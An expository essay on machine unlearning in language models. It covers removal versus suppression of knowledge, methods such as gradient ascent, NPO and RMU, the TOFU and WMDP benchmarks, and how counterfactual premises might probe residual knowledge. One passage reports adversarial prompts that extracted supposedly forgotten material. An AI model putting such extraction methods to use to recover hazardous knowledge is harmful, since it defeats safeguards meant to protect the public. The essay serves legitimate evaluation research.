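# Counterfactual Premises as Probes for Residual Knowledge After Unlearning

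## Unlearning, and the difference between removing and suppressing knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. In a large language model, which writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, the target may be a person's private details, the text of a novel or dangerous technical knowledge. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly".

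It is easy to check that a model has stopped giving an answer, but much harder to check whether the answer is still in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers look for remaining knowledge by rewording the question, sampling many answers, training the model a little further and inspecting its internal states. Another possible probe is a counterfactual premise, a statement in the prompt that contradicts the forgotten fact. The model's response might show whether it still holds the true one. Judging any of these probes requires a clear idea of what it would mean for the fact to be gone.

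The forget set is the collection of facts or texts that unlearning should remove, and the retain set is what the model should keep. An unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to a trained model. The reference model is trained in the same way as the original model, but without the forget set.

### Why developers want models to forget

The first motive for unlearning was privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased. According to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on the data, though that reading is open to dispute. Copyright is another motive. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point to the newspapers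 that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on their articles. They also mention a 15 million euro fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned.

Dangerous knowledge is a more recent concern. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. A jailbreak could not extract knowledge that the model does not have. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for unlearning knowledge useful for biological attacks and cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the project, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, makes the strongest version of the claim, that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

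Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning because the target is a set of specific, identifiable records. A dangerous capability has no such clear boundary, and a model may rebuild it by combining harmless facts that it was supposed to keep.

The obvious remedy in every case is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, which much of the literature calls the gold standard. For a large model this is very expensive, because it discards all the earlier training, and thousands of people might each request a deletion. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) describes a method called SISA, in which developers split the training data into parts and save intermediate models, so that they only have to redo the training affected by a deletion. They have to set this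 up before training starts, so it doesn't help with a model already trained without it. Most work on language models therefore tries to modify the finished model to approximate what retraining would have produced.

### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set, so the model becomes less likely to produce those texts. Used alone, it can ruin the model, so a common variant called gradient difference also lowers the loss on the retain set. Even then, the model is easily damaged. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that models began to produce gibberish after two passes over the forget set.

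Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It uses only worse answers, treating every answer in the forget set as one, and lowers their probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes NPO as more stable than gradient ascent. SimNPO drops the frozen copy and adjusts for answer length instead.

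Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out, RMU picks a random direction $u$ and a scale $c$, then trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text move toward the fixed point $cu$, while a second term holds the activations on retain-set text where they were. In symbols, with $h$ for the activations at the chosen layer and $h_0$ for those of the original model, the loss is

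$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retained text gets.

Training the model to refuse is the simplest method. Maini and colleagues pair each forget-set question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" and train on those pairs in the ordinary way, along with data from the retain set. Overwriting is similar, but it trains the model to give a false answer instead of a refusal.

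None of these losses measures whether the information is still in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probability of particular answers, refusal training on the probability of a stock sentence, and RMU on activations at one layer. Any of them might remove knowledge as a side effect, but a low loss doesn't prove that it did. Reviews therefore disagree about how to classify the methods. *SoK* (2025) classifies unlearning by intention and treats gradient ascent as the typical method when removal is the goal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies it by outcome and places most gradient-based methods at its lowest level, where the model has only stopped producing the text under standard prompts.

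### Three test beds

The TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) dataset consists of short biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each author, 4,000 in all, covering details such as birthplace, parents' professions, genre and book titles. A researcher first trains a model on all of them, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which gives forget sets of 40, 200 or 400 questions. Because the authors are invented, the researcher knows that the model learned about them only from this dataset. It also takes little compute to make a reference model by training the same starting model on only the remaining authors. Questions about real authors and general world facts test how much the unlearning has damaged the model's other knowledge.

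That control makes TOFU less like real cases. A model learns about TOFU's fictitious authors in a brief final round of training, whereas a famous person or book appears in thousands of documents throughout its training. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich took on a case at this other extreme when they tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. Maini and colleagues call the results promising, but they cite later work by Shi and colleagues that found some of the information still present, and they ask what forgetting could mean for something so widely discussed. The task has no reference model, because making one would require training a large model on web text with every review, fan page and passing joke about Hogwarts removed.

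WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Each question has four choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge close to dangerous information without including that information. The first version had 4,157 questions and introduced an unlearning method called CUT. *The WMDP Benchmark*, as published at the ICML conference, has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with RMU. Li and colleagues used CUT to lower the scores of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although its scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target, dropped a lot.

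WMDP has no reference model either, and chance accuracy of 25% is a rough substitute. A model never trained on the dangerous material might still score above that by ruling out one or two implausible options.

### Truth ratio and Forget Quality

On TOFU a proper comparison with a reference model is possible, and the benchmark's main score makes one. It starts from the truth ratio, which compares how likely a model finds wrong answers with how likely it finds the right one. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the right answer and $A$ a set of five wrong answers in the same style. Then

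$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} .$$

$P(a \mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $a$ given question $q$, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent keeps answers from looking improbable just because they are long. The formula uses a paraphrase because training on one exact wording inflates the probability of that wording.

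One question in TOFU is what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. Suppose a model gives the right answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers an average of 0.15. The truth ratio is then 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, so the right answer is much more probable than the average wrong one. If both figures were 0.3, the ratio would be 1, and the two would be equally probable. A ratio above 1 means that the wrong answers are more probable on average than the right one.

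Forget Quality compares these ratios across two models. The researcher computes the truth ratio of every forget-set question in the unlearned model and again in the reference model, which gives two distributions. Write $F_U(r)$ and $F_R(r)$ for the share of questions with a ratio of at most $r$ in each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two curves,

$$D = \sup_r \, \lvert F_U(r) - F_R(r) \rvert ,$$

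and Forget Quality is the p-value of that test: the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 0 means that the models plainly differ. When Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on all the authors with one that had never seen a tenth of them, the p-value on the missing tenth was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

A strength of the design is that it penalizes a model for forgetting too much. A model that gave the true answers extremely low probability would differ from the reference model, as would one that remembered everything. Even a model that has never been trained on the forget set can predict much of its text. In *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), such a model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers when it was shown the earlier tokens of each answer. Much of an answer is grammar or repeats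 the question, so an unlearned model that scored zero on this measure would have lost more than the facts about the authors.

A high Forget Quality still establishes little. It means that one statistical test, run on one set of wordings, did not detect a difference between two distributions, which does not show that they are the same. The result also depends on the number of questions. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Kim and colleagues report average scores of 0.81 for NPO and 0.84 for SimNPO with the 40-question forget set, and 0.00 for both with 400 questions. Larger forget sets are harder to unlearn, which probably explains most of the fall, but a test with 400 data points also detects differences that a test with 40 would miss. The score also pools the questions, so a model could match the reference model's overall distribution while still favoring the truth on a few facts.

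The Forget Quality test also doesn't try to extract the forgotten answers. Gupta and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, applied several unlearning methods that reached a Forget Quality above 0.91 on the 40-question forget set, and then attacked the resulting models with prompts that a second model wrote and refined. By their measure, between 73% and 84% of the responses leaked forgotten material, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Their measure relies on an automated judge with a low threshold, and people who checked ten responses by hand agreed with the judge on seven. A model never trained on the material would also produce some apparent leaks by chance. Even after generous allowance for both problems, a score of 0.91 cannot be evidence that the answers are gone.

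### Three criteria for having forgotten

The claim that a model has forgotten a fact may mean that the model no longer gives the answer, that nobody could distinguish it from the reference model, or that nobody can recover the information from its weights by any method. The table applies each criterion to three awkward cases.

| Case | The model no longer answers | It is indistinguishable from the reference model | The information is not recoverable from the weights |
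|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact but refuses | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The model gives a false answer | Met | Only if its errors look like the reference model's guesses | The answer alone cannot settle it |
| The fact follows from retained facts | Not met | Met | Not met |

A model can meet the first criterion just by refusing to answer. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a blanket refusal drives the usual measures of overlap with the true answer to zero, while a model that had never seen the data would keep guessing and would sometimes be partly right. The effect of refusal also tends to be limited to certain wordings. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that forgetting can hold for one form of a question while an equivalent form still brings out the answer. The second criterion catches refusal because the reference model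 would have made up an answer, not because it detects remaining knowledge. A model that had truly lost the fact and had also learned to say "I do not know" would differ from the reference model in the same way, even though it had no knowledge left to find.

Li and colleagues tested whether models unlearned with CUT still know the answers but refuse to give them. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This rules out concealment that a linear classifier could detect, but other tools or further training might still recover the knowledge.

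A false answer is the hardest kind to interpret. If an unlearned model replies that Carmen Montenegro writes romance, it may have lost the true genre and be guessing, or it may still store the genre but have been trained to give a different reply. Models that lack information often invent it, so a reference model would also get the question wrong much of the time, and the error alone favors neither explanation. The pattern of errors is more informative, because a reference model's guesses should scatter over plausible genres, while a model trained toward a particular falsehood will keep repeating it. However, scattered errors are also compatible with stored knowledge.

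In the third case, the model can infer the forgotten fact from the retain set. For example, an invented novelist's birthplace, Lisbon, might be in the forget set while the retain set still contains the statements that she was born in the same city as her brother and that he was born in Lisbon. A model that answers "Lisbon" when asked where she was born is still giving the forgotten answer, and anyone with the weights can extract it. But the reference model would also answer "Lisbon", so the unlearning fully meets the second criterion.

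Bogen and colleagues describe a real case, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licenses. Its data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own holiday photographs, and the model draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse. Whether that counts as a failure depends on why the data was excluded. Excluding a particular picture satisfies someone who objected to its use, but not a studio worried about imitation. If a model can piece together a weapons recipe from ordinary chemistry, it would reassure nobody that a reference model could do the same.

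The second criterion has an exact form, and it shows how the last two columns of the table connect. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the weights $\Theta_U$ of the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ of the reference model are random quantities. Unlearning is exact if the two have the same distribution. It is approximate, with tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every set $S$ of possible weights

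$$\Pr[\Theta_U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta ,$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Any probe, from a reworded question to further training, is a procedure that somebody carries out on the weights, so the bound covers its results as well. If a certain probe draws the forgotten answer from the reference model 5% of the time, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ it can draw it from the unlearned model at most about 6.5% of the time. Indistinguishable weights therefore guarantee that no probe finds anything extra.

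In practice, nobody has such a guarantee for language models. Bogen and colleagues observe that nearly all the methods with proofs were made for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and do not carry over directly to language models. Researchers instead compare behavior on a list of prompts. Xu and colleagues stress that exact unlearning means equal distributions. Agreement on a finite set of prompts does not show this, because behavior may still differ on a prompt that was not tested.

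The case of the novelist from Lisbon also shows that the third criterion needs the reference model as a baseline. Without it, a model could meet the criterion only by losing things that its permitted knowledge implies. So removal means that the information from the forget set is no longer in the weights, and hence that no probe finds more in the unlearned model than in the reference model. Suppression means that the information is still in the weights but ordinary questions no longer bring it out. Residual knowledge is whatever the unlearned model holds about the forget set beyond what the reference model holds.

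*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* includes a level between removal and suppression, where unlearning has weakened knowledge inside the model without deleting it, so part of it may come back. Barez and colleagues see a mismatch between this middle level and the law, which treats data as either deleted or not. A probe can show that some knowledge remains, and sometimes how much, but a negative result does not rule out knowledge that the probe failed to detect.

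### A dispute over the word

Researchers use "unlearning" for both removing knowledge and suppressing it, which seems a problem if removal is so much more than silence. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines the aim as to "eliminate or suppress" knowledge, then in the next sentence gives the expected result as a model that retains none of it. Yoon and colleagues argue that this loose usage does harm. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the task of taking an exact list of training data and producing a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without it. They would call refusal training, overwriting and lowering the probability of certain answers by other names, such as alignment, editing or suppression.

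They object mainly to the evidence papers give for unlearning. A paper may present its goal as deleting data and then report success because the model scores close to zero on forget-set questions, but a model can get that score by refusing to answer. They consider TOFU broadly sound because it includes a reference model, but note that several later papers use its questions without the reference model. They say WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, since it doesn't target a defined part of the training data. They also worry that question-and-answer tests can miss lasting effects of the data. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and must then unlearn it. The model might refuse every problem from that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of that training.

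One objection is that stopping a model from answering is often enough. Yoon and colleagues accept this where the goal is only to control what users see, and say that such work should describe its goal that way. If retraining a frontier model for comparison is impossible, they say a stand-in will do as long as the researcher states what it is, for example the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set. They could even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that its qualifiers determine what counts as evidence. That concession considerably weakens their argument about vocabulary, but it doesn't affect their case for requiring a baseline.

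Triantafillou and colleagues also want stricter terminology, but they use the words the other way round. They use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call machine unlearning, which is undoing the effect of specific examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples illustrate, so that the model matches one that never saw any instance of it. The two goals can require very different changes to the model. If a fact appears in many documents, removing one of them has almost no effect, so untraining that document may mean leaving the model as it is, while unlearning the fact would take a substantial change.

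This disagreement determines which reference model to use when probing a model. A model retrained without the text of the Harry Potter novels, but with the reviews and fan sites, will still name Harry's two best friends. An unlearned model that names them therefore passes if the forget set was the text of the novels, but shows residual knowledge if the forget set was everything about Harry Potter.

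## What a counterfactual premise is and how ordinary models respond to one

Once a researcher has chosen a reference model, they need questions that it and the unlearned model would answer differently. One way to write such a question is to include a counterfactual premise, which contradicts the fact being tested.

We will use the novelist from Lisbon as the example and call her Marta Quintela. The fact has a subject (Quintela), a relation (place of birth) and a value (Lisbon). A counterfactual premise keeps the subject and relation but changes the value, so the fact $(s, r, o)$ becomes $(s, r, o')$ with $o' \neq o$. The relation $r$ must allow only one value. "Quintela was born in Lima" contradicts the fact because nobody is born in two cities, but "Quintela writes romances" does not contradict "Quintela writes historical fiction", because a novelist can write both. Even capital cities can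 allow more than one correct value. When Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) paired countries with false capitals in *Memory vs. Context?*, they had to drop the pairs in which the substitute city was also a correct answer.

Under this definition, a premise is counterfactual if it contradicts the truth, regardless of what the model learned. The premise that Quintela was born in Lima creates a knowledge conflict in a model trained on her biography, but it is only new information to the reference model, which never saw the biography. The probe is meant to detect this difference in the models' answers.

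### The forms of a counterfactual premise

A false presupposition is a false claim that a question takes for granted. "Does Marta Quintela regret that she was born in Lima?" asks about her feelings, and either a yes or a no accepts the birthplace. Linguists recognize a presupposition by checking whether it survives negation. "Quintela does not regret that she was born in Lima" still assumes that she was born there. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) lists the kinds of expression that carry such assumptions, including verbs like "regret", verbs of change like "stop", and clauses that begin with "after" or "when".

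An explicit supposition presents a false statement as hypothetical, as in "Suppose Quintela had been born in Lima. What language would she have spoken at school?" The user does not claim that she was born there, and "had been" suggests that she was not. "Spanish" is therefore a good answer, whatever the model knows about her. To elicit her real birthplace, the user has to ask where she was actually born.

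The third form is a document that states the false fact as true. The prompt might contain a short biography in which Quintela is born in Lima and grows up near the harbor, followed by the question of where she was born. It is often unclear whether the user is testing reading comprehension and wants "Lima", or is checking the biography for errors and wants "Lisbon".

A model should therefore go along with a supposition and correct a false presupposition. How it should respond to a counterfactual premise in a document depends on the instructions.

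### Prompts that look similar

Some prompts resemble these but contain no counterfactual premise. One kind only sets up a hypothetical scene: "Imagine you are a librarian filling in a catalog card for Marta Quintela. What do you write under place of birth?" The scene is made up, but nothing in it contradicts the fact that Quintela was born in Lisbon.

A claim of authority is not in itself a counterfactual premise. "I am Quintela's biographer and have permission to see her records" may well be false, but it is a statement about the user, not about where Quintela was born. The prompt contains a counterfactual premise only if the user also says she was born in Lima.

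A true hint, by contrast, gives the model part of the answer. Given "Quintela was born in a capital city on the Tagus", a reference model with some knowledge of geography could infer the rest. A prompt can easily combine an expert persona, a false biography and a hint about the river. If the model then answers "Lisbon", nobody can tell which of the three led to that answer.

### How a model can respond

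The table shows possible replies to the question of whether Quintela regrets being born in Lima.

| Response | Example of a reply | Does it disclose Lisbon? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with the true value | "She was born in Lisbon, not Lima." | Yes |
| Bare correction | "She was not born in Lima." | No |
| Adoption | "No, she speaks fondly of Lima." | No |
| Refusal | "I have no information about this author." | No |
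| Wavering | "She was born in Lima, though some call her a Lisbon native." | Only if Lisbon is one of the options |

Wavering can also happen across replies, with Lima in one sample and Lisbon in the next. Only a reply that names Lisbon discloses the fact, and even that reply may not prove that the fact is stored.

Published results rarely use such fine categories. Studies using false documents usually count how often a model gives its remembered answer, the document's answer or something else. Sieker and colleagues sort replies into accommodated, rejected and imprecise. A reply can count as a rejection without supplying the true fact, so a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that models often disclose that fact.

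### From stubborn models to receptive ones

Most of the evidence on ordinary models, meaning those that have had no unlearning, concerns false documents. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such documents by entity substitution. They took a passage that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. In one example, the passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in April 1917, and the model was asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

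They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and summarized the results in a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies with the original answer and $p_s$ the share with the substitute. A model that gives the original 20% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time has a ratio of about 0.29. The other 30% of its replies, which match neither, drop out of the calculation.

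The researchers mainly tested versions of T5, a text-generating model, that they had trained further to answer questions from a passage. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. Those trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often. On familiar questions, the rate rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Models also tended to keep the original answer when the substitute was implausible. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, the models kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

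Later summaries of these figures tend to omit that much of the "memory" came from the question-answering training itself. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. After Longpre and colleagues mixed substituted passages into the training data, the 29.5% ratio fell to 2.6%. The models had learned to rely on the passage, and nothing suggests that they had lost the facts.

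In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that entity substitution made models look more resistant to false passages than they were, because it leaves clues to the original answer. For example, a passage edited to call London the capital of the USA may still mention the Washington Monument, which points to Washington. They therefore had ChatGPT write each false passage from scratch.

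Their procedure first has the model answer a question from memory, without any document, and write out the background that supports its answer. ChatGPT then writes a fluent passage supporting a different answer, and a separate classifier confirms that each passage supports its answer. Next, the model reads its own background passage and answers again, and the researchers discard the question if the answer has changed. On PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata facts, between 2% and 17% of answers changed at this step, depending on the model. For the remaining questions, the model chooses between its own answer, the false passage's answer and "uncertain".

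The models in this study also tended to keep their memorized answers when given word-swapped passages, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When the passages were fluent, they usually adopted the passages' answers instead. Eight models shown only counter-evidence on PopQA had memorization ratios ranging from 1.7% to 15.8%. Because the same models read both kinds of passage, this is good evidence that the quality of the writing caused the difference.

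Models returned to their remembered answers more often when a passage in the prompt supported them. With one passage on each side, the ratios rose to between 43.0% and 65.4%, and GPT-4 kept its own answer about half the time even when two passages contradicted it and one agreed. The order of the passages strongly affected some models. A small Llama 2 model's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last.

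"Memory" in this study means whatever the model would answer unaided, whether or not it is true. ChatGPT got about as many PopQA questions wrong as right. In one example, a model's "memory" was that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the "counter-memory" was the correct answer, Otto Preminger. So the ratios measure how firmly models hold to their own answers, which are not always correct.

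### Why the results differ

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the earlier studies disagree because they put models in different situations. If a model sees only a false document, the quality of the document should matter most. If the prompt also involves the model's own answer, the strength of its memory should matter most. If the prompt states which source to use, that instruction should outweigh the other factors.

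The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, grouped by Wikipedia page views into those about obscure, moderately well-known and famous subjects. The false document was one unhedged sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model first answered in an earlier turn of the conversation, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, another version warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table gives the share of replies that adopted the false answer. The last column counts only replies that gave one of the two answers.

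| Model | Correct without any document | Adopts: sentence alone | Adopts: after giving its own answer | Adopts: told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

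The instruction in the prompt had by far the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini nearly always gave their own answer, even though the false sentence was still in their context.

The theory is weakest on the quality of the evidence, because the experiment did not vary it. The results even count a little against that part of the theory, since one unsupported sentence swayed most of these models almost every time. Longpre and colleagues' models were also much smaller and trained for a narrower task, so better prose can't explain the whole gap between 2021 and 2026. Still, fluency does seem to help. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models and compared a bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The passage raised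 adoption in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Even a clear instruction to answer from memory doesn't always stop a passage from changing a model's answer. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first asked each model the same questions in several wordings and kept only the consistent answers as its beliefs. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with a belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that boulders had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. They also varied the task, asking the model to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone or answer from its own knowledge.

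The contradictions hardly affected copying. But when GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. GPT-5.5 did far better under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but the two experiments used different models and materials. Sun and colleagues used full passages, and their questions came from datasets in which more than one answer is defensible, so a plausible contradiction had real support. If a false biography of Quintela is long and plausible, an instruction to ignore it might not be enough.

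The strength of the memory matters too, though less consistently. When the models had already given their own answers, Llama adopted the false answer for 84.6% of obscure subjects and 53.8% of famous ones. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 94.6% and 71.0%, while Gemini's barely differed. Xie and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4, which kept its remembered answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions when given passages supporting both that answer and a conflicting one. Of the 31 models Fouilhé and colleagues tested, 17 clearly favored memory more for countries whose names are common in ordinary text, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not show this effect.

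Popularity may not be the best measure of how strongly a model holds a fact. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that false contexts override permanent facts more easily than facts that change often, and that how often a fact changes predicted persuasion better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata tested a similar idea by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found that the count added no predictive value beyond popularity. This is probably because PopQA consists mostly of settled facts about films and books, for which the number of edits is a poor indicator of whether a fact has changed. Quintela's birthplace is both obscure and permanent, so it should be easy to override by either measure.

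The prompt's wording can outweigh all of this. In Fouilhé and colleagues' basic prompt, a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" precedes a question about Poland's capital. With that wording, Qwen3-14B never favored the true capital. When the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", the same model favored the true capital 95% of the time. The model had stored the fact, but a researcher who tried only the first wording would have seen no sign of it.

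The same study shows that a model can seem to adopt a false premise over its memory when it has no relevant memory. On questions about who wrote a book, small models almost never answered from memory when the prompt contained a false sentence. But the smaller Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name any of the authors even without the false sentence, so they had no memory to override. Whether an unlearned model still has the memory is the question in dispute, and this check cannot settle it, because the model does not answer correctly without the premise.

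Augenstein adds that models resist what they read more often in artificial conflicts than with documents that a search engine would really return. This is a serious objection to using these experiments to predict how search-based chatbots behave, but it matters less for probes, which are artificial conflicts by design.

### False presuppositions

People often ask questions with false presuppositions. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and found a false presupposition in roughly a quarter of them. One person asked how power plants store current, which they do not do. Other false presuppositions are harder to spot, such as the one in a question about Newton's third law that makes sense only if both forces act on the same object. The models tested were moderately good at finding what a question assumed but struggled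 to judge whether the assumption was false.

Sieker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each based on the false assumption that a politician had done something at another party's conference. One question was whether the audience failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the Christian Democrats' conference. Each of three models answered every question three times, and human annotators classified the replies. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84.1% of its replies and accepted it in 10.0%. Llama-3-8B rejected it in only 15.6% and accepted it in 50.0%, and the remaining third were too vague to classify. Mistral-7B accepted it in 91.5%.

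The annotators had easy cases because the researchers deliberately made the assumptions implausible. Knowledge of Klingbeil's party is enough to raise doubt that he spoke at the conference, even without any record of the event, and GPT-4o cited his party in one of its rejections. A birth in Lima offers no such clue because many novelists were born there, so correcting the question would require knowledge about Quintela in particular.

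Some models reject true premises as well as false ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, asked models to judge both true and false presuppositions. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash, working without outside evidence, correctly rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, rejected every false one and accepted just 17% of the true ones. A score based only on false presuppositions would make OLMo look better informed than Gemini, even though it rejected most presuppositions whether they were true or false. In Quintela's case, a model that denies she was born in Lima might just as readily deny that she was born in Lisbon.

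Those figures come from prompts that asked for fact-checking. Without that request, the models rarely challenged a presupposition. The rate of correction depends on how strongly the prompt encourages checking, as well as on the model's knowledge.

### Suppositions and word cues

When a supposition is explicit, it is hard to tell whether a model has followed it or merely picked up on its vocabulary. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested this by giving models a sentence that began "If cats were vegetarians", followed by a sentence about what families would feed their cats, and comparing the probabilities of the endings "fish" and "cabbages". A matching context stated that cats are carnivores. The larger of their two datasets had more than 10,000 such items.

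GPT-3 preferred "cabbages" in 71.3% of the items after the supposition and in 2.5% after the true statement, so it could override the fact that cats eat fish. Four smaller models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet, also moved toward "cabbages", but less strongly. In all five, the preference for the imaginary ending was stronger where the model's knowledge of the real-world fact was stronger, so that knowledge did not prevent the models from producing the imaginary ending and may have helped.

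But a model could get these results just by associating "vegetarians" with "cabbages". To check, the researchers kept the supposition and began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right ending again. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell from 71.3% to 28.0%, but GPT-2's fell only from 53.7% to 51.9% and RoBERTa's from 61.4% to 57.3%. The smaller models, then, were mostly responding to the nearby word. GPT-3's preference fell less sharply on a small set of hand-written items, from 68.8% to 56.2%.

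A last experiment replaced the cats with unspecified pets so that background knowledge could not help. The only clue that the pets were not vegetarians was the grammar of "if the pets were". On the large dataset, GPT-3 chose "fish" in 47.6% of items after this conditional, compared with 32.2% after a plain statement that the pets are vegetarians. The grammar had some effect, but the word "vegetarians" still influenced GPT-3's choices more strongly.

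All of these models are several generations old, and newer ones may well handle "in reality" better. The weakness also appears with negation. Fouilhé and colleagues told models that a country's capital is *not* a certain city. The smallest Pythia model favored that city almost as often as when it was told that the city *was* the capital, while the largest was much less likely to. So if a model is given the supposition about Lima and then answers that Quintela was really born in Lima, it may only be repeating the last city in the prompt.

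### Knowing the fact and adopting the premise anyway

The five models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly on their own, so their high rates of adopting false answers may come mainly from questions they couldn't answer. The study largely addresses this possibility by separating the questions that each model had answered correctly. For these questions, the prompt restated the model's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence.

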